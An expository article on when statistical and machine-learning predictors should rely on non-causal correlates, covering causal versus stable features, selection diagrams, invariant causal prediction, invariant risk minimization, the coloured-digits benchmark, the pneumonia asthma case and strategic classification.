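# When a predictor should rely on non-causal correlates

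## What a non-causal correlate is and why predictors use one

A non-causal correlate is a feature that carries information about the thing being predicted without being one of its causes. Open umbrellas on a street are good evidence of rain, though they don't cause it. Statistical models and machine-learning systems readily pick up such features and often gain accuracy from them, but the correlation can break. In a town where people also carry umbrellas against the sun, a predictor that relied on umbrellas would wrongly predict rain on hot, sunny days. Anyone who builds or judges a predictor therefore has to weigh the accuracy a correlate adds now against the risk that it will fail later. Dropping the correlate removes that particular risk, but it can sometimes reduce accuracy under the changed conditions as well.

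Some vocabulary first. The *target* is the quantity or label to predict, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, and a *feature* is any measurement that serves as input. A *domain* is one source or setting of data: a hospital, a state, a year. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, treat a domain formally as a joint probability distribution over features and target. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one the predictor meets in use. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on new data from the training domains, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data from a domain that played no part in training. The ordinary way to train is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM): pool the training data and pick the predictor $f$ with the lowest average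 error on it,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting $f(x_i)$ when the truth is $y_i$. That average contains no record of which domain a case came from, or of why a feature goes with the target.

### Four kinds of feature

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. According to *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023), a feature in such a graph can be associated with the target because it causes the target, is an effect of the target, or shares a cause with the target.

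Some features are *causes* of the target. Smoking raises the risk of diabetes, so a record of past smoking is a causal feature in a diabetes predictor. *Anti-causal features* are effects of the target. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, so blood pressure helps to predict diabetes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) also classes health insurance as anti-causal, because the cost of treatment pushes people with diabetes to get cover. Of the paper's 25 diabetes features, 13 were harder to classify and are labeled only "arguably causal". Obesity, for instance, leads to diabetes, but insulin therapy can also add weight.

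Separating causes from non-causal correlates is harder still with images. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue that most machine-learning tasks infer causes from effects. A photograph, for example, is an effect of the animal in front of the camera. On that view, an image classifier restricted to causes would have no inputs, so it must rely on the effects that will remain predictive.

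A feature downstream of one of the target's causes is a *proxy*. In an example from Bell and Wang's *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024), somebody with a light meter and no calendar could predict the tides fairly well, because the moon's phase governs both the tidal range and how bright the night is. *Testing for Feature Relevance* (2017) points out that such a feature becomes useful when the cause behind it is unavailable. If the predictor already has the moon's phase, the light meter adds little.

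The remaining kind is an *artefact of data collection*, a feature that correlates with the target because of how the cases were gathered. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Technicians place a small metal token at the edge of each X-ray, in a slightly different spot at each hospital, and a network could use details like this to identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random image without it; guessing gives 0.5.) The network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on new images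 from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana.

Zech's network learned more than which hospital a patient was in. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it still scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the National Institutes of Health. Part of what else it learned may have been which department the patient was in. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite such pneumonia networks as relying on the tokens instead of learning the signs of disease, which overstates the case for Zech's network.

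The kinds can overlap. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) discusses photographs of skin lesions on which clinicians have marked certain areas. The disease changes the skin, and the clinician decides where to mark it based on how it looks. The mark is therefore both an indirect effect of the disease and an artefact of how that clinic takes its pictures.

### Causal and stable are different properties

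*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a *stable* feature as one for which $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of the target given the feature, is the same in every domain. For an *unstable* feature, that probability changes between domains. The definition does not mention causation, and in practice a feature is often stable or causal but not both.

The moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two have a stable link even though neither affects the other. Moving the water with a machine would not change the light. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The difference in skin tone affects one symptom, but another may accompany the disease in the same way in both populations. If it does, the causes of the disease form a stable set of features with or without that second symptom. The larger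 set may well predict better.

Including the causes in that set matters. Suppose that in every population, 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have some symptom. A person with the symptom has a 90% chance of being sick where half the population is sick, but a 50% chance where one person in ten is sick. The symptom on its own is therefore an unstable feature, even though the disease produces it in the same way in both places.

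Causal relations can vary between places too. Randomized trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis assign it by chance, so a difference in disease between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups is an effect of the vaccine. Yet *Recent advance in the development of tuberculosis vaccines in clinical trials* reports that its efficacy against lung tuberculosis in adolescents and adults ranges from 0% in South India to 87% in the UK. *Protection by BCG vaccine against tuberculosis* (Mangtani, Abubakar and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 18 trials and found stronger protection further from the equator, where people are exposed to fewer related bacteria in the environment. Vaccinated infants had 0.41 times the tuberculosis rate of unvaccinated ones. For older people the ratio was between 0.81 and 0.88, close enough to 1 that the vaccine may have had no effect. The review suggests that earlier infection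 or exposure may mask or block the vaccine's effect. A predictor fitted in Britain with vaccination status as its only input would badly mislead a clinic in South India.

Causal theory expects the relation between an outcome and the full set of its causes to stay stable across domains, but few datasets contain every cause. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, using data from Nastl and Hardt. In the income data, place of birth and race were classed as causes, but their relation to income changed considerably between domains. Many features outside the causal group, in this and other datasets, had relations to the outcome that barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured variables affected the results. Either way, someone choosing features for a predictor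 could not have relied on the label "causal" to find the stable ones.

### What writers mean by "spurious"

Much of the literature calls a troublesome correlate "spurious", and the word carries several meanings. In statistics it means non-causal: the correlation is a coincidence, or a third variable drives both sides. Machine-learning researchers seldom mean that. Bell and Wang went through 287 papers and found causal terms in 12 of them. The commonest complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalize to new data. In 104 papers the objection was that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that using it does harm, and in 53 that a human doing the same task would not use it. (Some papers raised more than one.)

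*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when people have no reason to expect it to last in its present form. Ye and colleagues use "spurious" more to mean irrelevant, and list background, texture and secondary objects as "non-essential" features of an image. Their formal definition calls a spurious attribute non-predictive of the label, which cannot be literally true of the training data, or no predictor would learn to use the attribute.

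A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses and sound in another. A statistician would call night brightness a spurious predictor of tides, but a sailor can still use it to predict them well. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often toxic, because those groups attract abuse, and Bell and Wang accept this correlation as true and stable. A filter that relies on it will still flag harmless comments in which people name their own identity. The objection is to this harm, and testing the filter in new domains might never reveal a problem because the correlation holds there too. No correlation survives every conceivable change, so saying that one "fails to generalize" means little unless researchers specify the change, which Bell and Wang say they rarely do.

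### Why ordinary training uses every informative feature

If data are unlimited and the data distribution does not shift, an extra feature can never raise the lowest achievable error, known as the Bayes error. A rule can ignore the extra feature, so the best rule with it is at least as good as the best rule without it.

*Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012), a study of how to diagnose scrapie in sheep, reaches the same result by splitting groups. In an invented example, 100 sheep look identical on every feature so far, and 60 of them are sick. The best guess is "sick" for all of them, which gives 40 errors. Now add a yes-or-no feature that 50 of the sick sheep and 10 of the healthy ones have. The best guess becomes "sick" for sheep with the feature and "healthy" for the rest, and the errors fall to 20. If the sick sheep had been the majority on both sides of the split, the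 guesses would not have changed and the errors would have stayed at 40, which is the most that any split can leave.

Both arguments depend on whether the feature adds information, not on whether it is a cause. A feature that can be computed from the others adds none, and *Theoretical Foundations of Forward Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information* (2017) proves that including it does not change the lowest achievable error. The arguments do need their two assumptions, though. With limited data, an extra feature gives the training procedure another way to fit noise, and the scrapie study reports that error rises again beyond some number of features. If the distribution shifts, the rule that was best before may be a bad one.

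ERM aims at the lowest average error on the training data, so it draws on whatever is informative there. Arjovsky and colleagues show how strong the pull can be with a cause $X_1$, a target $Y$ and an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

The best prediction from both features is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2 .$$

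With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the effect gets ten times the weight of the cause, and using both reduces the mean squared error from 10 with the cause alone to about 0.9. But the weights depend on $\sigma^2$, so they differ from domain to domain, and if something overwrites $X_2$ with an arbitrary number, the prediction shifts with that number. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is far less accurate in the training domain, but changes to $X_2$ don't affect its predictions.

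### The coloured digits

A smaller example makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Images of handwritten digits are labelled "low" for 0 to 4 and "high" for 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so the label suggested by the digit's shape matches the given label 75% of the time in every domain. The images are also coloured, mostly red for "high" and green for "low", so that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training. After training, it agrees at some other rate, which nobody knows in advance. Shape is the *core feature*, which determines the label in this set-up apart from the noise, and colour is the correlate. A *restricted model* uses only shape and is right 75% of the time in every domain, while a *full model* uses both shape and colour.

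If the errors of shape and colour are independent, both are right for 67.5% of the training images and both are wrong for 2.5%. They conflict on the other 30%, where colour is right three times as often as shape. The best full model therefore always predicts the label that colour indicates, and it scores 90% in training. Shape affects only the probability the model should assign to that label, which is about 96% when shape and colour agree and 75% when they conflict. In use, the model's accuracy equals the share of new images in which colour matches the label, so it beats the restricted model as long as that share stays above 75%.

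These round figures simplify the dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues published. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and flipped each label with a probability of 25%. They then coloured each image according to the resulting label, but made colour and label disagree 20% of the time in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the two training domains as equal in size, so colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training data, compared with 10% of the test data. The network trained with ERM was 87.4% accurate in the training domains and 17.1% accurate in the test domain. A network trained on grey versions of the images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. The size of the first network's drop depends on the test domain that Arjovsky and colleagues chose. If colour had agreed with the label 80%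 of the time there, the network that relied on colour would probably have been more accurate than the one trained on grey images.

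## Judging whether a correlate will keep its link to the target

In the coloured-digits example, using colour helps as long as it matches the label on more than 75% of the images the predictor meets in use. Nobody can determine that future rate from the training images alone, but somebody who knows how the images got their colours, and what will be different in use, may be able to judge whether the rate will change. The first step in deciding whether to rely on a correlate is to draw this knowledge as a causal graph and read off which features should keep their relation to the target.

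### Marking what may change

In a causal graph, a variable's *mechanism* is the way its value results from its direct causes and chance. A *selection diagram* is a causal graph used to compare two domains. It has an extra node that stands for the domain, with an arrow from that node to every variable whose mechanism may differ in deployment.

Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*. Smoking and genetic factors both cause lung cancer, and both differ between the training population and the one where doctors will use the predictor, so the domain node has an arrow to each. If no other cause of lung cancer differs, people with the same genes and smoking habits have the same risk in both populations, and a predictor that uses both features will carry over. A predictor that uses only genes won't, because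 its estimates depend on how many people smoked in the training population.

*D-separation*, the general version of this check, covers every path from the domain node to the target, whichever way the arrows point. If the chosen features block all of these paths, the probability of the target given those features is the same in both domains. Whether a variable blocks a path depends on the arrows beside it. Including the variable among the features blocks the path if the arrows run straight through it (domain → smoking → cancer) or both point away from it (brightness ← moon → tide).

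When two arrows on a path point into the same variable, the rule is reversed. The path is closed unless the features include that variable or anything downstream of it. Suppose a disease raises a skin reading, but the reading is also two points higher in one population, among both sick and healthy people. A patient with a reading of 5 is then less likely to have the disease in that population than elsewhere. Knowing the patient's population still helps predict the disease after the reading is known, so the relation between the reading and the disease is not stable.

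If the domain node has an arrow directly to the target, no feature can block it, so the graph identifies no safe set of features.

### The skin-cancer example

Kostin and colleagues give a skin-cancer example in which the features are two causes and two symptoms. The domain node has an arrow to the symptom that depends on skin tone, but nobody knows whether it should also have an arrow to the other symptom. The answer determines whether a predictor can safely use that other symptom along with the causes.

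A version with numbers makes it possible to compare the options. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the causes, $X_3$ the symptom that depends on skin tone, $X_4$ the other symptom, and $Y$ the target, treated here as a quantity:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4 .$$

Each $U$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and so is each cause in the training population. In the new population, the mechanisms of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each add an extra $t$, while the mechanism of $X_4$ stays the same.

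The best prediction from the causes alone is $X_1 + X_2$. It misses by $U_Y$, so its mean squared error is 1 in both populations. Adding $X_4$ helps because $X_4 - X_1 - X_2$ equals $U_Y + U_4$, a noisy reading of $U_Y$. The best estimate of $U_Y$ is half of that reading, which lowers the error to 1/2. Adding $X_3$ gives a second noisy reading. The best estimate is then a third of the sum of the two, and the error in training falls to 1/3. But in the new population the reading from $X_3$ is too high by $t$, which shifts the prediction by $t/3$ and adds $t^2/9$ to the error.

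| Features used | Error in training | Error in the new population |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 2 | $2 + t^2$ |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and $X_4$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 | $1/3 + t^2/9$ |

The set with $X_4$ is as safe as the causes alone, and it halves the error. Shifts in the causes don't increase its error, because the predictor has both causes as inputs and adjusts for them. The full model has an even lower error for small shifts, up to $t = \sqrt{3/2}$, or about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the noise. For larger shifts it does worse, and its error grows without limit as the shift increases.

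All this assumes that the graph is right to omit the arrow to $X_4$. If $X_4$ also shifted by $t$, the set that includes it would have an error of $1/2 + t^2/4$, and the causes alone would have a lower error once $t$ passed about 1.4.

### The largest safe set

Suppose the target's own mechanism stays the same and no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the variables in the graph. Then the largest safe set contains every candidate predictor except the target's direct effects whose mechanisms may change and everything downstream of those effects.

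Variables downstream of $X_3$ are easy to overlook. Suppose doctors prescribe a cream according to how $X_3$ looks, and follow the same guideline in both populations. The prescription has a stable mechanism, but it must still be excluded because it carries information about $X_3$ and so opens the same path. Now suppose $X_4$ leads to a biopsy, and only the rules for biopsies differ between the populations. The biopsy can stay if $X_4$ is also in the model, though it won't improve the prediction.

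Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, call the useful part of this safe set the *stable blanket*. It consists of the target's direct causes, its unshifted direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group helps because it explains the part of an effect that the target didn't produce. Kostin and colleagues use the same name for the whole safe set. With unlimited data the two sets predict equally well, and Pfister and colleagues prove that no other stable set has a lower mean squared error.

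The stable blanket shrinks as more variables shift. If nothing shifts, it includes every feature that adds information, and if every variable except the target shifts, it includes only the direct causes. Using only the causes is therefore right in that worst case, but when some of the target's effects keep a stable link to it, doing so reduces accuracy without improving stability.

The rule no longer holds when there are hidden common causes. There may then be many largest safe sets, none of which contains another. Kostin and colleagues report that there can be as many as $2^{d/4}$ for $d$ features, or 1,024 for 40 features.

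### Testing which relations agree across domains

Often nobody can draw the graph with confidence. With data from several domains, researchers can instead test which relations have stayed the same so far. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed one such method, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. A fast version for linear models works as follows:

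1. List every subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit one regression to the pooled data and compare the prediction errors across domains. Reject the subset if their average or their spread differs by more than chance would explain.
3. Report the features that appear in every surviving subset.

The full set of direct causes should pass the test, as long as nothing has changed the target's own mechanism. If the test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the set of direct causes passes at least 95% of the time. When it does, any feature shared by all the passing subsets must be a direct cause, so ICP selects a non-cause at most 5% of the time. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 set-ups, and ICP's error rate stayed within that limit in all of them, while the error rates of the other methods reached 40% or more.

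In one example, the activity of the yeast gene YMR321C varied more in strains with a deleted gene than in ordinary yeast, so the empty subset fails the test. Among cells with the same activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that gene passes. ICP will report YPL273W as a cause unless another subset that passes leaves it out.

This caution means that ICP can miss real causes. With a single domain there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes the test and ICP reports no causes. The same can happen when the domains differ too little. Peters and colleagues give conditions that guarantee ICP finds every cause in a linear model. One is a separate experiment on each variable other than the target, though in some graphs a single well-placed experiment is enough. The number of subsets to test also doubles with each added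 feature and passes a million at 20 features. For their data on 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues first cut the candidates to ten per target and then tested subsets of at most three.

A predictor that uses only some of the causes can also do badly. Suppose the skin-cancer data came from two training populations that differed only in $X_1$. Every subset that includes $X_1$ would pass ICP's test and every other subset would fail, so ICP would report $X_1$ alone. That predictor has the largest training error (first row of the table), and its error grows with the shift because it doesn't account for the change in $X_2$, whereas a predictor that uses both causes is stable.

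*Stabilized regression*, the method of Pfister and colleagues, instead keeps the surviving subsets that predict best and averages their predictions. They tried it on 315 protein measurements from the livers of mice on high-fat or low-fat diets, to find which of 3,939 genes were related to a known cholesterol gene. Many of the genes it selected most often belonged to the cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one, and the method could separate links that held across diets from links that didn't. In the skin-cancer case, though, it would make the opposite mistake to ICP's and keep the symptom that is about to shift, because the full set of four features passes the test and predicts best in training.

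Hidden common causes can make even the true set of causes fail the test. Kostin and colleagues ran ICP on gene-activity data with one target gene and nine others, and it accepted none of the 512 possible subsets of the nine. They attribute this to the many unobserved variables. Accepting no subset avoids false claims about causes, but it gives the person building a predictor nothing to use. Peters and colleagues outline a variant that allows for hidden variables, but the computation needed for the general form of its test grows exponentially with the number of features.

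### Invariant risk minimization

ICP needs a list of meaningful features, and a photograph is only a grid of pixels. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with the coloured digits, builds the comparison between domains into the training of a neural network. The network turns an input into a score $\Phi(x)$. For each training domain, IRM checks whether multiplying all the scores by some factor $w$ would reduce the error there. If it would, the network pays a penalty:

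$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

Here $R_e$ is the average error in domain $e$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. The derivative is zero when a slight rescaling of the scores would not reduce the error.

In the published version of the coloured digits, a network that relies on colour ought to be 80% confident in one training domain and 90% confident in the other. No single level of confidence suits both, so the penalty can't reach zero. Shape is equally reliable in both domains, so a network that relies on shape can avoid the penalty. With a large enough $\lambda$, training favours a network that relies on shape, even though colour predicts better.

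The penalty works only if the training domains differ in a way that changes the best predictor. For the two skin-cancer populations that differ only in $X_1$, the full model is the best predictor in both, so it incurs no penalty. Kostin and colleagues point out that IRM then gives the same model as ordinary training, which relies on $X_3$.

IRM sometimes fails to detect differences between domains. In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) study a linear model in which the average of each non-causal feature shifts by an amount $\beta$ that depends on the domain. ICP can detect the difference whenever $\beta$ varies, but the IRM penalty depends on whether $\beta^2$ varies. If the shifts in three domains are −1, 1 and 1, the squares are all equal and the penalty vanishes. In simulations with those shifts, IRM separated causal from non-causal features with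 an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 1.00 for shifts of 1, −1 and 0.

Vlontzos and colleagues propose a check for models that are already trained. It replaces a feature's values with values from a reference domain and measures how much the predictions change. If the change differs a lot between domains, the feature is suspect. The check can't detect a feature that shifts by 1, −1 and 0 across three domains when the third is the reference, because the other two are equally far from it. It would also wrongly flag a genuine cause whose distribution differs between sites, as patients' ages often do.

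IRM also handles hidden causes poorly. If an unmeasured cause of the target differs between domains, there may be no stable relation for the network to learn. Kostin and colleagues note that ordinary training often beats methods in this family on realistic benchmarks, partly because the training domains don't reveal which features are stable.

### Why training data cannot settle the question

Whether $X_4$ will keep its link to the target at the next clinic cannot be determined from the skin-cancer predictor's training data alone. The same data are compatible with the link holding and with it changing. Any method that uses only those data must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Collecting more cases does not help, and adding more training domains is not enough on its own, because the argument holds for a thousand clinics as well as for two.

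Testing in more domains can still be useful because it can expose relations that have already failed somewhere. But a relation that passes every test may still fail later. Health insurance might be an equally good sign of diabetes in every hospital in a country because all the hospitals operate under the same law. A change in that law could weaken the link in all of them at once.

To conclude that a relation that has been stable across the training domains will also hold in a new one, Pfister and colleagues have to assume that any dependence on the domain that could upset the relation already shows up as a difference between the training domains. This is plausible if the next hospital is much like the ones in the data, but much less so if it has a new kind of scanner. Telling which case applies requires knowing something about the hospital that isn't in the data.

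The size of past differences matters as well. Pfister and colleagues work through a case with one cause and one effect whose level shifts between domains, where all the noise has variance 1. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives the effect a weight of

$$\frac{1}{2+V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the shifts across the training domains. With no shifts the weight is 0.5, and with $V = 8$ it is 0.1. Very different training domains can therefore wean even ordinary training off an unstable effect. If the shifts were mild in training and are large in use, the effect keeps more weight than it should.

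### When the graph is wrong

A causal graph adds outside knowledge, which can be mistaken. Ploddi and colleagues warn that such methods depend on strong assumptions about the graph, particularly which variables differ between populations. The obvious error is to trust a feature that later shifts, but removing a feature because it looks like a shortcut can also do harm.

Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) examine that second error in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*. Their example is a model that diagnoses heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The patient's age and body mass index affect the recording, but they can also contribute to heart disease itself. A high body mass index, for example, can enlarge the heart's main pumping chamber. Many published ECG models nonetheless leave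 out age and body mass index, which may seem prudent because a network could exploit their effect on the recording.

Suppose 10% of younger and 50% of older patients have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy at any age. In a clinic where 90% of the patients are young, 39% of those with a positive test are sick. In a clinic where 90% are old, 77% are. A restricted model that uses only the test result, trained at the first clinic, would classify everyone as healthy. It would be right for 86% of patients at the first clinic and 54% at the second. A full model that also uses age would classify older patients with a positive test as sick, and it would be right for 89% and 81%. Its accuracy is lower at the second clinic because older patients are harder to diagnose, but its predicted probabilities are correct at both.

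The selection diagram leads to the same conclusion. The domain node has an arrow to age, and age has an arrow to the disease, so a model has to include age to block that path. In simulations where the covariate (a background variable such as age) caused the disease, Blaas and colleagues found that a model given the covariate performed as well as the best possible model however the patient mix changed. A model without the covariate, or one trained to ignore any trace of it in the biomarker, could perform much worse than the best that the biomarker allowed.

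They also simulated a different graph, in which the covariate and the disease are linked only by a hidden common cause, and that link varies from place to place. Neither model was robust there, and either could perform better. Whether to include the same column of a dataset may thus depend on one arrow in the graph, and leaving it out is not automatically the cautious choice.

The evidence from real patients is weaker. Blaas and colleagues trained networks on a public collection of 21,837 ECGs, with and without the patient's age, and raised the share of patients over 74 in the test data from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age gave small gains for some diagnoses and did not reduce the AUC. Before relying on their graph, they had checked that the rate of each diagnosis within an age band stayed about the same as the age mix changed. This check is good when diagnoses from the new domain are available.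 Here it was almost certain to pass, because they had created the shift by selecting patients by age, whereas two real hospitals could differ in many other ways.

### What to ask about each kind of feature

Every arrow from the domain node depends on a judgement about what would have to change for a particular feature's link to the target to fail, and about how likely and how large that change is.

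The risk with a cause is that an unrecorded condition will strengthen or weaken its effect. Earlier exposure to related bacteria, for example, may change how well the BCG vaccine works. This risk is much smaller in moving from one British city to another than in moving from Britain to South India.

With an anti-causal feature, it helps to trace the steps from the target to the measurement. Diabetes raises blood pressure through processes in the body that are much the same everywhere, although better treatment could weaken the link. Diabetes affects insurance cover through prices and laws, which a single reform can change within a year. Checking that the model includes the causes of the target also helps, because a symptom on its own is an unstable predictor wherever the disease rate varies.

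A proxy that shares a cause with its target can stop predicting it if either one's link to that cause breaks. For example, the brightness of the night can help predict the tides because the moon affects both. A new street lamp beside the light meter could break the link between the moon and the measured brightness, and this is far more likely than a machine moving the water and breaking the link between the moon and the tides.

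Artefacts of data collection deserve the least trust. A new hospital has no reason to place the metal tokens on its chest X-rays in a way that matches its rate of pneumonia, so we should expect the link to fail on its images.

The choice of model depends on both the likelihood and the size of a change. Suppose many clinics of equal size adopt the skin-cancer predictor, and the symptom $X_3$ shifts by $t = 2$ in only some of them. The full model's error is 0.78 in the clinics with the shift and 0.33 in the others, while the model that uses the causes and $X_4$ has an error of 0.5 in all of them. On average, the full model is more accurate if fewer than 37.5% of the clinics see the shift. If the shift is twice as large, that limit drops to about 9%.

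## Correlates that fail once the predictions are acted on

In the clinic example, the symptom shifted for reasons unrelated to the predictor. Sometimes using the predictor causes the shift, in which case people can often foresee it.

A barometer reading doesn't cause rain, but it predicts rain because both depend on air pressure. It still predicts rain when people respond by taking umbrellas, since that doesn't change the air pressure. This is *forecasting*, where using the prediction changes neither the outcome nor the features. *Intervening* means using a prediction in a way that changes one or the other. Forcing the barometer's needle up, for example, wouldn't prevent rain, and the needle would stop predicting it. The change can come from the person who decides how to treat a case, from the people the predictor scores, or from another system that developers train to score well on it.

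### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers on a project based in Pittsburgh looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the rest. Among the roughly 30% of test patients the models rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

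*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's systems, which learned if-then rules, found in one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds that asthmatic people probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster. The project's doctors thought these explanations probable, but they are not measured effects.

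Asthma isn't strictly a non-causal correlate here. It probably makes pneumonia more dangerous, and it also leads doctors to treat the patient more intensively. The records show the two effects combined:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_a P(Y \mid X, a)\,\pi(a \mid X).$$

Here $Y$ is death, $X$ is the patient's features, $a$ is the treatment, and $\pi(a \mid X)$ is how often doctors gave that treatment to such patients. A model trained on the records estimates the left-hand side. If doctors then use the model to choose treatments, they change $\pi$, and the estimate no longer applies.

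In an invented example, asthmatic patients die 6% of the time with intensive care and 26% of the time without it, and 95% of them receive it. Their overall death rate is 7%, compared with 11% for all patients, so a model ranks them as safer than average. If doctors follow the model and give intensive care to only 5% of them, their death rate rises to 25%, which means 250 deaths per 1,000 asthmatic patients instead of 70. Retraining on the new records would make asthma look dangerous, and doctors would return these patients to intensive care. The next round of retraining would then make asthma look safe again.

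The test data could not have revealed the problem, because every patient in them had also been in hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, acknowledge that their rule learner had actually learned to predict the risk of dying in hospital. Cooper and colleagues state that their project depended on the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This was probably false for asthmatic patients.

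The harm never happened because the researchers judged the neural networks too risky to try on patients, even though they were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, but they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression, a simpler model, instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change that weight by hand.

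Caruana and colleagues later used the 14,199 patients to train a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It also learned the asthma pattern, and it predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too receive earlier or more aggressive care.

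Dropping asthma from the model would only partly fix the problem. In the invented example, the model would then predict a risk of about 11% for asthmatic patients, the same as for everyone else, but their risk without intensive care is 26%. Wheezing, another feature in the data, might also act as a proxy for asthma. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts could instead make the asthma term positive, but the experts couldn't determine from hospital records how large to make it.

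A better remedy is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment, which requires data on patients who received different treatments. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. It also widened the target to include severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. An asthmatic patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care would thus count as having a bad outcome, but one who was admitted as a precaution and recovered without complications would still look low-risk.

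Even these records are biased, because doctors send home the patients who seem well, partly for reasons nobody writes down. Assigning patients to home or hospital at random would remove the bias, but the 1997 study rejects this as unethical. It proposes randomizing which doctors can consult the model and comparing how their patients fare.

Sudden jumps in risk can help identify features whose link to the outcome depends on treatment. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* analyses the same pneumonia database and finds that the death rate jumps at certain levels of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Without treatment, risk would probably rise smoothly, so a jump suggests that doctors treat patients differently on either side of a threshold. This check wouldn't work for asthma, because patients either have it or don't.

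Deaths among asthmatic patients sent home would at least have exposed the error. In other cases, acting on a prediction makes it come true. Suppose doctors used to give up early on patients with a certain symptom, and a model learns that such patients nearly always die. If doctors then withhold treatment because of the model, the patients die and the model looks accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe such cases in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

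### When people respond to the score

People who know what a predictor measures may change it to get a better result. In research on *strategic classification*, the usual assumption is that a person with features $x$ chooses the change $a$ that maximizes

$$f(x+a) - c(a;x),$$

where $f$ is the score and $c$ is the cost of the change to that person. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that the original form of the problem assumed that the true outcome stays the same when the features change. In practice it may change as well: a student who studies to pass a test can also learn the subject.

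Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish two ways people respond to a predictor. *Gaming* changes the prediction but not the target, while *improvement* changes the target for the better. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help write.

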